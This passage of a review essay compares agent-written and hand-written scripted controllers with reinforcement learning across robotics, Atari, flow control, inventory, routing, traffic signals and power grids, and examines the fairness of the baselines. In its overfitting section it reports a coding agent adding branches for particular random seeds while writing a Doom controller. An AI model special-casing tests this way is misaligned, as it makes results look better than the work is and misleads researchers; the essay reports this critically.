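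Both scores are higher than SAC's in the walking tests described earlier (4,514 and 10,538), although the versions of the robots may differ. But SAC had no physics model, and a real robot has no exact model of its own physics to plan with. The planning also adds 384 simulated steps for every real one in an early version that tried 48 corrections over eight steps, or 384,000 in a full run. Weng's total of 106,300 steps for the Ant search doesn't include these simulated steps. The gait's score without planning, 3,160, is a fairer comparison with SAC's 4,514, and is still well above the fixed oscillators' 1,235.

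Other agent-written scripts for these robots did much worse. *EvoPolicyGym* (Wang, Song et al., 2026) gave coding agents 128 training runs on each of 16 tasks. GPT-5.5, the best agent overall, scored 990 on Ant and 602 on HalfCheetah. Ant gives one point for each of 1,000 steps that the robot stays upright, so 990 is about what it would score by standing still. A researcher who used the Ant script as a baseline would unknowingly be comparing against a trivial policy.

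Weng's broadest test covered 57 Atari games. Codex worked on each game six times without supervision, three times with screen images and three times with the console's memory, for 342 runs in total. The table shows the median score across games, on a scale where 1 is a human player's level.

| Controller | At 1 million steps | At about 10 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts that read the screen | 0.32 | 0.81 |
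| Scripts that read the memory | 0.26 | 0.59 |
| PPO, two implementations | Clearly lower | 0.88 and 0.92 |

The scripts improved faster, but PPO had overtaken them by 10 million steps. Memory access doesn't explain the scripts' results, since the scripts with access did worse. When Weng counts only the best of the six runs on each game, the scripts' median rises to 1.18, but PPO's figures don't benefit from the same selection. The median also doesn't show the large differences between games. The scripts did relatively well on Tennis and Skiing, while PPO was far ahead on Atlantis and Road Runner.

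In Montezuma's Revenge, a hard exploration game, one run scored 400 points with a fixed list of 86 short manoeuvres. The list works from one particular start and hardly depends on what is on the screen, much like the SMAC agents that won battles by choosing actions according to elapsed time. Weng presents this case as an example of what ordinary if-then rules can't handle.

### Controlling fluids

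*Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (Garnier, Viquerat and Hachem, 2026) provides the closest comparison with RL. Its 13 simulated tasks include reducing drag on a cylinder with small jets, calming convection in a heated fluid and damping waves on a falling liquid film. The main coding agent was GPT-5.5 in Codex.

Each search for a script had the same budget of simulator steps as the RL training it was compared with, and steps in abandoned tests counted toward that budget. The agent could not read hidden variables or copy the simulator to look ahead, which ruled out the kind of planning in Weng's Ant script. The best script beat the best of three RL algorithms on eight tasks, tied on two and lost on three.

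One of the clearest wins was in a turbulent channel, where actuators on both walls blow or suck fluid to reduce friction. At each point on the wall, the script computes

$$s = -0.264\,\hat v + 0.211\,\hat u$$

where v̂ is the flow towards or away from the wall and û the flow along it, both relative to the average for that wall. It then smooths the signal between neighbouring points, subtracts the mean and limits the result. Drag fell by almost 40%, compared with about 30% for the best RL agent.

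One of the losses was on the cylinder with jets, where the script scored −0.12 and SAC 0.00. Garnier and colleagues call this slightly below RL, which understates the gap. Two weaker scripts that scored about −0.33 and −0.35 still beat the uncontrolled flow, so the main script may have achieved as little as 64% of SAC's improvement. They don't discuss the other two losses in the text.

The RL agents received little tuning. Six of the tasks come from FluidGym, which Becktepe, Franz and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control*. They trained PPO and SAC with a software library's default settings and warn that the results may not show either algorithm at its best. The other seven come from *beacon, a lightweight deep reinforcement learning benchmark library for flow control* (Viquerat, Meliga and colleagues,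 2024), where PPO also has mostly default settings, with only training length and batch sizes chosen for each task. The coding agent, by contrast, could change every rule and constant in its script after each test. The earlier quadrotor papers had the opposite imbalance. The result of 10 out of 13 is therefore good evidence against RL with standard settings, but much weaker evidence against well-tuned RL.

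Some of the tasks also require only a simple controller. For a fluid-mixing task, the agent wrote a script that switches between two actions every 42 steps and reads no sensors. Another script follows a fixed schedule of 18 numbers. On one convection task, the published script controls 15 heaters but the standard task has 10, so those results may not be directly comparable.

Flow control needed better scripted baselines. Becktepe and colleagues list nine earlier studies that compared a learned controller only with no control. In their own tests on a large turbulent channel, the best RL policies did about as well as opposition control, a classical rule that counteracts the flow near the wall.

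### AAArena: contests against human programs

*Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top?* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents against programs people wrote to win. Its benchmark, AAArena, uses 12 games and 1,920 archived entries from a yearly programming contest at Tsinghua University. The coding agent gets the rules and the source code of the entry that ranked 40th. It can play 128 test matches against opponents of its choice, with detailed replays, and can have its program rated against the whole archive 16 times.

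Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the seven agents, took first place in six of the twelve games. It ranked from second to fifteenth in the other six, and none of the other agents came first in those games. First place means a higher rating than every human entry, so an agent can take it without beating the top human entry head to head.

The agents did worse in games with longer rules. Yang and colleagues rewrote each game's rules in a common formal language and measured their length by counting the elements. Agents reached first place in five of the six games with the shortest rules and in one of the six with the longest. With only 12 games this is a loose pattern, and length is a poor measure of difficulty, since by the same count Go has shorter rules than any game in the benchmark. More practice helped only a little. When GLM-5.3, another of the agents, got three times the budget in four games,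 it improved in two and came first in none.

AAArena compares agent-written scripts with human-written ones. It includes no trained networks, and Yang and colleagues leave the comparison with RL to future work. It is still useful for the question of weak baselines because it suggests that a coding agent can often write a script as good as a motivated programmer's, at least when the rules are short.

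### Scripted or learned?

A controller written by an AI coding agent runs as ordinary code, but the agent produced it by trial and error. Wang and colleagues tried to define "heuristic" for their benchmark and gave up, because it becomes unclear what counts as a heuristic once a program contains tuned numbers or trained parts.

For a baseline, the finished controller matters more than how someone developed it. If explicit rules solve a task, the task doesn't require a trained network, regardless of who wrote the rules. By that standard, most of the programs in this section are scripts, but a few are borderline. For example, the cylinder script in the flow-control study multiplies each sensor reading by its own fitted weight, much like the linear policies that researchers train for walking robots.

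### What to count as effort

Environment steps are the easiest resource to equalise, and Garnier and colleagues did so, but this leaves out the agent's own computation. In their study, Codex cost an average of $11.90 per task and Claude Opus 4.7 cost $12.79. In AAArena, the seven agents used between 260 million and 1.45 billion tokens (pieces of text that the model reads or writes) for the 12 games. Weng doesn't convert the agent's reading, coding and video-watching into a compute budget.

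The language model's own training is harder to count. Comparing PPO and a coding agent at equal steps is an unfair test of which learns faster, because PPO starts from random weights and the agent starts with much of what people have written about control, perhaps including published solutions to the same benchmark. This matters less when the agent's script serves as a baseline, since a human engineer writing one would also start with years of other people's knowledge. A sensible report would give the steps, tokens and price of each search, but leave out the cost of training the language model, since its users share that cost across millions of other tasks.

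Scores also depend on which agent writes the script. On seven of the flow-control tasks, with the same prompts and simulation budget, GPT-5.5 averaged a normalised score of 1.13 and Gemini 3 Pro averaged 0.50. Results also vary between searches by the same agent. In AAArena's tests on the game Pacman, GLM-5.3 reached a rating of 2,097 in one search and 2,704 in another with apparently the same settings. By the usual rating formula, the better program should win about 97% of games against the other. A baseline from a single search may therefore be weak by chance, as may a network from a single training run.

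Coding agents also reduce the work of tuning networks. *Embodied First Exam* (2026) describes HARBOR, in which a team of agents sets up simulations, designs rewards and tunes reinforcement learning. To tune the scripted and learned controllers equally, researchers could give the same agent the same budget for each.

### Overfitting to the test

An agent that revises its code after every test can end up with rules that work only on those tests. While writing a script for the shooting game Doom, Codex tried separate branches for particular random seeds, but the final version does not include them. The Breakout constants may have a milder form of this problem, since Codex adjusted them to fix failures in a few games, and three perfect games are weak evidence that they work in others.

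Wang and colleagues guard against inflated scores by keeping two sets of test cases on a server, hidden from the agent. After the search, the server uses 16 cases to choose the best version of the script and another 32 to score it. In a two-legged walking task, GPT-5.5's best version scored 271 on the first set and 249 on the second. Without the second set, the paper would have overstated the result by about 9%.

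AAArena rates the agent against the same archive of opponents that determines its final rank, which is based on the agent's best rating. Yang and colleagues say that their results don't measure performance against unseen opponents.

### Does readable code make safety easier to check?

For some properties it does. The script for the falling film of liquid ends by combining a new command ã, which it has limited to between −1 and 1, with the previous action:

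$$a_t = 0.16\,\tilde a_t + 0.84\,a_{t-1}$$

A reader can prove from this code that the action never leaves that range if it starts there, and that it never changes by more than 0.32 in one step. No amount of testing could prove the same about an unknown program. But an engineer could get the same guarantee for a neural network by applying the same limit and smoothing to its output. In either case, the guarantee does not cover whether the film stays stable, because that also depends on the fluid.

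As with AutoAscend, length makes a script harder to check. Claude Opus 4.7's scripts in *EvoPolicyGym* averaged 77 branches on the tasks that needed perception or memory. Even in the short Breakout script, the loop-breaking rule looked harmless on its own and caused a failure only late in the game. Someone reading the Ant script can't tell what the robot will do next, because that depends on the outcome of its planning.

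None of the four studies by Weng, Garnier, Wang and Yang reports harmful events separately from the score, even though Wang and colleagues include parking and roundabout tasks. The closest to a safety measurement is a stability test on the cylinder with jets, in which Garnier and colleagues ran the controllers for 400 steps instead of the usual 80. PPO lost stability soon after step 80, while the script and SAC remained stable. This favours the script over PPO, but SAC did equally well without readable code.

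*COvolve* (2026) has a language model write control code for cars in the CARLA driving simulator. It instructs the model to make the car stop at red lights and brake if its input is invalid, but also to maximise a single score. A script that follows such instructions would still need a separate collision count, for the same reasons a learned agent would.

*DriveVLM-RL* (2026) does count collisions, but in that paper a language model wrote the reward functions and RL trained the drivers. Two of these drivers had collision rates of 0.77 and 0.93, compared with 0.15 to 0.25 for the paper's own method, which judges danger from camera images. The impacts were very slow, about 0.5 km/h. Because the drivers were neural networks, their collisions are evidence about the rewards but provide little evidence of how safely a car would drive if an agent wrote its controller directly.

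## Inventory, routing, traffic signals and power grids

Operations research studies decisions such as how much stock to order and which road gets the green light. Its standard rules are decades old, and mathematicians have proved how well some of them perform. A reader can therefore check quickly whether a paper compared its learned agent with the right rule. In most of these fields, a bad decision wastes money or time, but on a power grid it can cause a blackout.

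### Ordering stock

The usual rule for restocking is the *order-up-to rule*. The shop sets a target level and orders whatever is missing:

$$\text{order} = \max(0,\ \text{target} - \text{in stock} - \text{on order})$$

If the target is 50 and the shop has 18 items in stock and 12 on order, it orders 20. A *capped* order-up-to rule also limits the size of each order, so with a cap of 15 the shop would order only 15. The cap is useful when deliveries are slow. Without it, one unusually busy day triggers a large order that may arrive weeks later, when demand is back to normal.

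If customers are willing to wait for an item that is out of stock, the simple rule is optimal under standard assumptions. If they leave instead, it isn't, but Huh and colleagues proved in 2009 that it approaches the optimum as a lost sale becomes more expensive relative to storage. Xin proved in 2021 that capped rules approach the optimum as delivery times grow.

Gijsbrechts, Boute, Van Mieghem and Zhang (2022) tested deep RL on three classic inventory problems: a shop that loses sales when it runs out of stock; a company that can buy from a slow, cheap supplier or a fast, expensive one; and a chain of warehouses that supply each other. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), deep RL matched strong heuristics on some of the problems, but only after resource-intensive tuning, and specialised rules often beat it.

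Training can also fail badly on some random seeds. *Delayed Heuristic-Behavior-Target Coupling for Off-Policy Reinforcement Learning in Inventory Control* (2026) reports PPO's final cost in five training runs on one inventory task. Four runs ended with costs between 70 and 75, and the fifth with a cost of 66,971, so the average of about 13,450 is far from the cost of any single run. A version of PPO that also uses a heuristic reached costs as low as 53, but it failed on the same seed as plain PPO, with a cost of 5,893.

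The largest success for learning combines a network with the old order-up-to formula. In *DeepStock* (2026), the network sets the target from the current stock and a large amount of other data, and the formula turns that target into an order. If the network raises the target from 50 to 60 in the example above, the order rises from 20 to 30. Since October 2025, this hybrid has managed restocking for every product that Alibaba sells on its consumer platform.

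According to the survey, DeepStock held less stock than an already tuned system while providing the same service level. That is a much better test than beating an untuned rule. The formula also made training easier. The developers had to try 32 configurations without it, and 7 with it, before PPO beat a rival training method. For another RL algorithm, the number fell from 17 to 11.

DeepStock uses the order-up-to rule, with a network that changes the target according to circumstances. Its success therefore doesn't show that learning beats the rule itself. A rule with a fixed target would be a weak baseline for measuring the network's contribution, because it ignores the other data the network uses to set the target. A stronger baseline would set the target from an ordinary sales forecast.

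### Planning routes

In a vehicle routing problem, a fleet of vans has to serve every customer while driving as little as possible. One of the simplest scripts, random insertion, takes the customers in random order and adds each one where it lengthens the route least. The best classical solvers are much more elaborate. LKH-3 repeatedly replaces connections in a route with better ones, and HGS combines parts of good solutions and improves the results by local search.

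Accorsi, Lodi and Vigo published guidelines in 2022 for bringing tests of learned routing methods up to the standards of operations research. Many papers now use strong classical solvers as baselines. *Rethinking Positional Encoding for Neural Vehicle Routing* (2026) compares its networks with five of them, including HGS and LKH-3. It runs several with default or recommended settings. This is less of a problem than it would be for a drone controller, because the solvers' developers chose those settings for this kind of task.

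*Survey on Neural Routing Solvers* (2026) tested classical and learned solvers on 228 problems. The table shows how much longer their routes were than the reference solutions, averaged over the problems each solver finished.

| Solver | Under 1,000 stops | 1,000 to 10,000 | 10,000 to 100,000 | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LKH-3 (classical) | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.08% | 228 |
| Random insertion (simple script) | 10.6% | 15.3% | 16.4% | 228 |
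| SIL (learned) | 8.6% | 9.8% | 11.1% | 228 |
| INViT (learned) | 7.9% | 12.1% | 11.5% | 220 |
| LEHD (learned) | 4.9% | 20.1% | 49.4% | 186 |
| BQ (learned) | 5.0% | 19.0% | 52.0% | 164 |

LKH-3 is far ahead at every problem size. All four learned solvers beat random insertion on small problems, but LEHD and BQ do worse than it on larger ones. BQ solved only 4 of the 50 largest problems, so its overall average of 14.0%, close to random insertion's 14.1%, leaves out most of the cases where it does worst.

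LKH-3 also took much longer, running for about four hours on average on the largest problems, against seven minutes for SIL and nine seconds for random insertion. The LEHD and SIL results come from versions that build a route in one pass, so more search time might improve them too. The results don't include the quality of LKH-3's route after ten minutes, which would matter to a company that needs a route by then. McGreivy and Hakim's rule for equation solvers, that methods should be compared at equal accuracy or equal running time, also applies here.

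*Revisiting Learning to Delegate* (2026) reports much smaller gaps for methods that split a large problem into parts and solve the parts with a classical solver. Some of the rules for choosing the parts came from a language model. On one set of problems with 2,000 customers, the six methods ranged from 0.01% better than HGS to 0.33% worse, and all six beat LKH. With 500 customers, they were 0.7% to 0.9% worse than HGS. The time budgets were unequal, and HGS found no valid solution in 12 of its 1,080 runs, so the paper counted the starting solution for those runs. Even so, these hybrid methods came close to the best classical results, while the purely learned solvers in the survey did not.

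### The greedy algorithm and the graph network

A dispute about a simpler problem, called *maximum independent set*, shows how much a missing baseline can matter. A graph is a set of points, called nodes, some of which are connected. The problem is to find the largest group of nodes in which no two are connected. An organiser might solve it to choose as many talks as possible without any two overlapping.

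*Combinatorial Optimization with Physics-Inspired Graph Neural Networks* (2021), by Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber, used a neural network to find such groups. On graphs with up to a few hundred nodes, the network matched or beat the classical Boppana-Halldórsson method. It could also handle graphs with a million nodes, which were far too large for that method.

Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi (2022), in *Modern graph neural networks do worse than classical greedy algorithms*, compared the network with a simpler method:

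1. Choose the node with the fewest connections.
2. Add it to the group and delete it and its neighbours from the graph.
3. Repeat until no nodes are left.

On five nodes in a row, this greedy algorithm starts at one end and finds a group of three, which is the maximum. An algorithm that picks nodes at random could choose the second and fourth and end up with only two.

On random graphs where every node has five neighbours, the greedy algorithm found groups 6% larger than the network's. On graphs with a million nodes, it was also more than 10,000 times faster, even though it ran on a laptop. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi concluded that researchers should take a new method seriously only if it beats this algorithm.

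Schuetz, Brubaker and Katzgraber (2023) replied that these graphs have few connections, which suits greedy algorithms, and that their method also works on other problems. They also improved the network by changing its architecture and raising one penalty from 2 to 10. The improved network matched the greedy algorithm on graphs with three neighbours per node but remained slightly behind on graphs with five. The dispute therefore involved a poorly tuned learned method as well as a weak baseline.

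But the greedy algorithm is a weak baseline. With three neighbours per node, the improved network reached 94.7% of a theoretical upper limit. Angelini and Ricci-Tersenghi cite 98.4% for simulated annealing, a standard method that makes random changes and accepts harmful ones less often as it runs.

The reply also argues that the network's running time grows as n^0.8 for n nodes, while the greedy algorithm's grows as n^1.15. This difference helps the network only on very large graphs. At those rates, a network that is 100 times slower than the greedy algorithm at a million nodes would match its speed at around 500 billion nodes.

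*Unrealized Expectations* (Wu, Zhao and Arora, 2025) tested whether newer methods do better, including on graphs with many connections. The strongest classical solver in the paper, ReduMIS, combines greedy choices and local search with rules that shrink the graph. It ran on a single processor thread for up to 24 hours, while the learned methods had powerful graphics cards and up to 96 hours, including training. The greedy algorithm and the learned methods could keep the best of 20 attempts.

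| Method | Group size: 1,000 nodes, 10 neighbours on average | Group size: 3,000 nodes, 100 neighbours on average |
|---|---|---|
| ReduMIS (classical) | 316.1 | 201.5 |
| iSCO (random sampling, no learning) | 315.6 | 200.4 |
| DiffUCO (learned) | 311.7 | 194.1 |
| LwD (learned) | 311.3 | 190.8 |
| DIFUSCO (learned) | 303.9 | 171.4 |
| Greedy algorithm | 303.3 | 183.6 |
| LTFT (learned) | 297.0 | 184.0 |

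ReduMIS has the best result in both columns, and its lead over the learned methods is larger on the denser graph. This is evidence against the idea that learned methods look bad only because critics test them on sparse graphs. LTFT, which chooses one node at a time, does about as well as the greedy algorithm. Wu and colleagues compared the order in which the two methods choose nodes and found that LTFT had learned to behave much like the greedy algorithm.

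The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Wu and colleagues mostly used default settings for the learned methods. In the second column, LwD ran out of training time and DiffUCO had trained on other graphs. Almost every method did equally well on real networks, such as ones built from online discussions, so those graphs were too easy to show differences between the methods.

### Traffic signals

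A traffic signal switches between *phases*, each of which gives green to a set of movements that don't conflict. The *max-pressure* rule chooses the phase with the highest pressure, which is the number of cars waiting to enter the junction minus the number queuing on the roads they would leave by:

$$\text{pressure of a phase} = \sum_{\text{its movements}} (\text{upstream queue} - \text{downstream queue})$$

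Suppose 12 cars are waiting on the north-south road and 8 on the east-west road. The north-south cars would join a queue of 9 beyond the junction, and the east-west cars would join a queue of 1. The pressures are 12 − 9 = 3 and 8 − 1 = 7, so the east-west road gets the green light. A rule that serves the longest queue would choose the north-south road and send more cars into the queue of 9.

Varaiya adapted max-pressure to traffic signals in 2013 from a similar rule that schedules data packets in communication networks. *A Critical Review of Traffic Signal Control and A Novel Unified View* (2022) explains that max-pressure provably keeps queues from growing without limit as long as traffic stays within a certain range, even though each junction needs information only about the roads next to it. The longest-queue rule fails when the roads are saturated. But max-pressure doesn't optimise a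 model of the traffic, so a better controller is possible.

The basic max-pressure rule ignores the time lost when a signal switches. In *Decentralized Deep Reinforcement Learning for Network Level Traffic Signal Control* (2020), the max-pressure controller makes a new decision every 5 seconds. If a signal alternated between 5 seconds of green and 3 seconds of yellow, it would spend three eighths of its time on yellow. An engineer can reduce this loss by requiring a minimum green time or a minimum difference in pressure, and these settings should be tuned for a fair comparison.

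In 2021, Ault and Sharon released RESCO, a benchmark for learned signal controllers on simulated road networks with realistic junctions. They found that earlier learned controllers performed poorly on realistic layouts, and that a simpler method, which trains a separate neural network for each junction, beat them in many cases. A learned controller that wins on a grid of identical junctions may therefore do worse in a real city.

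*Expression Might Be Enough*, a 2022 conference paper, improved the max-pressure rule by also counting cars still moving towards the junction. The new rule beat the paper's baselines, which included learned controllers. RL agents given the same information did better still. Much of the earlier difference between rules and learned agents may therefore have come from what they could observe, as with the drones that could see the path ahead.

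Recent comparisons can be unfair to either scripted or learned controllers. *Reinforcement Learning-Based Traffic Signal Control for IoT-Enabled Intersections* (2026) compares an RL controller with a fixed timetable and with a rule that sets green time by queue length, but not with max-pressure. All three controllers faced the same traffic, so the result is good evidence about those two baselines but little evidence about stronger ones. *Knowing What Not to Do* (2024) includes max-pressure, but trains its learned baselines with one common set of settings instead of tuning them for each test.

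Hybrids are common here too. *A Review of Max-Pressure Traffic Signal Control Algorithms* (2026) cites PressLight, which brings the idea of pressure into RL, and a study that learns max-pressure control while accounting for the time lost in switching.

### How a power grid fails

Every power line can carry only a limited current. If a line stays overloaded for too long, it disconnects, and its power flows through other lines, which may then overload. Such a cascade can cause a blackout.

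Operators can pay power stations to produce more or less, which is expensive. They can also reroute power by changing how lines are connected inside a substation, which costs almost nothing but is difficult because there are so many possible changes. A test grid with 36 substations allows about 67,000 of them, nearly 98% at a single large substation.

The French grid operator RTE started the Learning to Run a Power Network contests in 2019 to find programs that can make decisions about running a grid. Agents act every five simulated minutes, and a run ends as soon as some customers lose power. *Learning to run a Power Network Challenge* (Marot, Donnot and colleagues, 2021) describes the 2020 contest, which had two tracks. In one, an opponent kept disconnecting heavily loaded lines. In the other, agents faced unfamiliar mixes of renewable energy. Each test covered 24 separate weeks.

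An agent that never acts scores 0, and finishing every week is worth 80. An agent scores −100 if it causes a blackout at the start or needs more than 30 minutes of computing time for the whole test.

A team from Baidu won both tracks with a trained network. It scored 59.3 on the track with the opponent, where the runner-up scored 46.9. The team had been stuck at about 45 until shortly before the deadline, when it changed its training method and gained about 10 points.

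The other track was much closer. Baidu won with 51.1, and a simple script that simulated 200 possible changes in a fixed order came second with 49.3. Marot and colleagues point out that this small gap limits how much machine learning can have added. The top ten teams on both tracks all used the simulator to check actions before taking them, so none relied on a network alone.

### An improved rule-based operator

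Lehna, Viebahn and colleagues (2023), in *Managing power grids through topology actions*, asked whether a better script could match RL. They started from the runner-up's entry on the track with the opponent, which already contained both kinds of agent. Its developers had simulated every possible change in many dangerous situations and kept the 208 that helped most often. The rule-based agent then worked as follows:

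1. If every line is below 90% of its limit, do nothing.
2. Otherwise, simulate the 208 changes and choose the one that leaves the most heavily loaded line with the lowest load.
3. Reconnect any disconnected line as soon as the rules allow it.

To build the RL agent, the developers trained a network to imitate this script and then improved it with PPO.

Lehna and colleagues added two rules that grid operators already follow. The first is *N-1 security*: the grid should survive the loss of any single line. For each possible change, the agent also simulates the failure of several important lines and looks at the worst result. Suppose the busiest line would be at 85% after change A and 92% after change B, but at 120% and 98% respectively if another line failed. The original script would choose A, while the improved one would choose B. This search added 300 changes to the original 208.

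The second rule returns the grid to its original layout, one substation at a time, when all lines are below 80% and the simulation shows that this helps.

| Agent | Average score |
|---|---|
| Does nothing | 0.0 |
| Older expert system | 26.5 |
| Original script | 38.4 |
| Script with N-1 rule | 41.9 |
| Script with both rules | 48.9 |
| RL agent with both additions | 49.1 |

The two rules raised the script's score by 27%, and two thirds of that gain came from returning to the original layout. The RL agent would have led the original script by almost 11 points, but it leads the improved one by only 0.2, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.85). The scores are averages over 30 repetitions of the test, and their spread is still compatible with a lead of about two points for either agent.

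The agents survived for similar lengths of time. Each week lasted about 2,000 steps, and both the improved script and the RL agent completed 4 of the 24 weeks in all 30 repetitions. No other agent completed any week in all 30. All the agents struggled most in winter.

The RL agent needed less computing time than the script, which may have to simulate hundreds of changes, many of them with several possible line failures, before it acts. The agent's network ranks all 508 changes at once, so the agent only has to simulate them in that order until it finds a suitable one. This advantage should grow with the size of the grid. De Jong, Viebahn and Shapovalova (2024), in *Imitation Learning for Intra-Day Power Grid Operation through Topology Actions*, trained a network to copy two scripts. The network alone did slightly worse than the scripts, but with a few added simulations it matched them using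 much less computation.

Lehna and colleagues' RL agent is a hybrid, since it follows the same rules as the script for doing nothing, reconnecting lines and restoring the layout. The tie therefore means only that a network was no better than a full search at choosing among changes the script had already selected, not that RL can do no better. Baidu's agent scored 59.3 on the same track, but it could also adjust power stations, which Lehna and colleagues' agents could not. A script with that option might have scored higher too.

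### Who won the contests

van der Sar and colleagues describe seven first-placed entries from 2019 to 2023, counting Baidu's double win once and the joint winners of 2019 separately. Six of the seven were hybrids. They call the seventh, one of the 2019 winners, purely RL-based because it didn't simulate its actions, but even its code contains a threshold below which the agent stays idle.

No pure script has won, but several have come close. In 2021, the second-place team ran the grid with a simple greedy rule and used a neural network only to help decide when to call a human. In 2022, agents without learning came second and third. The second-place team had also tried RL but couldn't get better results from it.

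The rankings suggest that learning adds something to a good set of rules but can't yet replace it. As in the BARN Challenge, though, the rankings also reflect differences between the teams. Baidu's team, for example, could train on 500 processor cores.

### Grid results from 2025 and 2026

*RL2Grid* measures how much the rules contribute by training the same RL algorithms with and without them. The table shows the share of a simulated month for which PPO kept the grid running.

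| Grid | PPO alone | PPO, idle when lines are below 95% | PPO, also restores the layout |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 substations | 74% | 99% | 97% |
| 36 substations, with line failures | 6% | 17% | 29% |
| 118 substations, maintenance only | 7% | 13% | 18% |
| 118 substations, with line failures and batteries | 4% | 18% | 28% |

The simple rules helped on every grid, even though the versions with rules trained for fewer steps. For DQN, another RL algorithm, the idle rule raised survival on the smallest grid from 7% to 86%. The Lagrangian method from constrained RL did badly even on that grid and often exceeded its safety limits. The main results don't include a script that simulates actions and picks the best, so they can't show whether the network is useful once the rules are in place.

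*Learning to Run Power Networks* (Zetto, Schäfer and Huang, 2026) tested more elaborate agents on a grid with 14 substations. A full run lasted 8,064 steps, or four weeks.

| Agent | Average share of the run survived |
|---|---|
| DQN | 1.1% |
| Does nothing | 10.5% |
| PPO, changes substations | 40.3% |
| PPO that first imitates a search | 51.2% |
| Tuned PPO with hand-written rules | 91.8% |
| AlphaZero-style search | 98.4% |

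DQN did much worse than an agent that never acts. PPO's results range from 40% to 92%, so a researcher could make almost any new method look good by comparing it with the weaker version of PPO.

The AlphaZero-style agent uses the simulator to try out sequences of actions before choosing one. With an earlier reward design, a version that searched without guidance from a trained network still survived 7,220 steps, or 90% of the run. Zetto and colleagues suggest that the agent's performance may come more from the search and the hand-written rules than from the learned policy. Their results are consistent with that, but the comparison doesn't include a script that searches without any training. They also report each agent's peak performance during training, so the figures are somewhat optimistic.

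A network can also learn from more than a script's final choices. The agent in *Learning Topology Actions for Power Grid Control* learns from the greedy script's simulated results for every possible change, including those the script rejected. Van der Sar and colleagues report that it outperformed the leading RL agents.

Average survival is a poor measure of safety, though. An agent that completes 98 of 100 months and causes a blackout at the very start of the other two has an average survival of 98%. So does an agent that causes a blackout 98% of the way through every month, even though it causes 100 blackouts instead of 2. Grid benchmarks would measure safety better if they also reported how many runs ended in a blackout and how many customers lost power.
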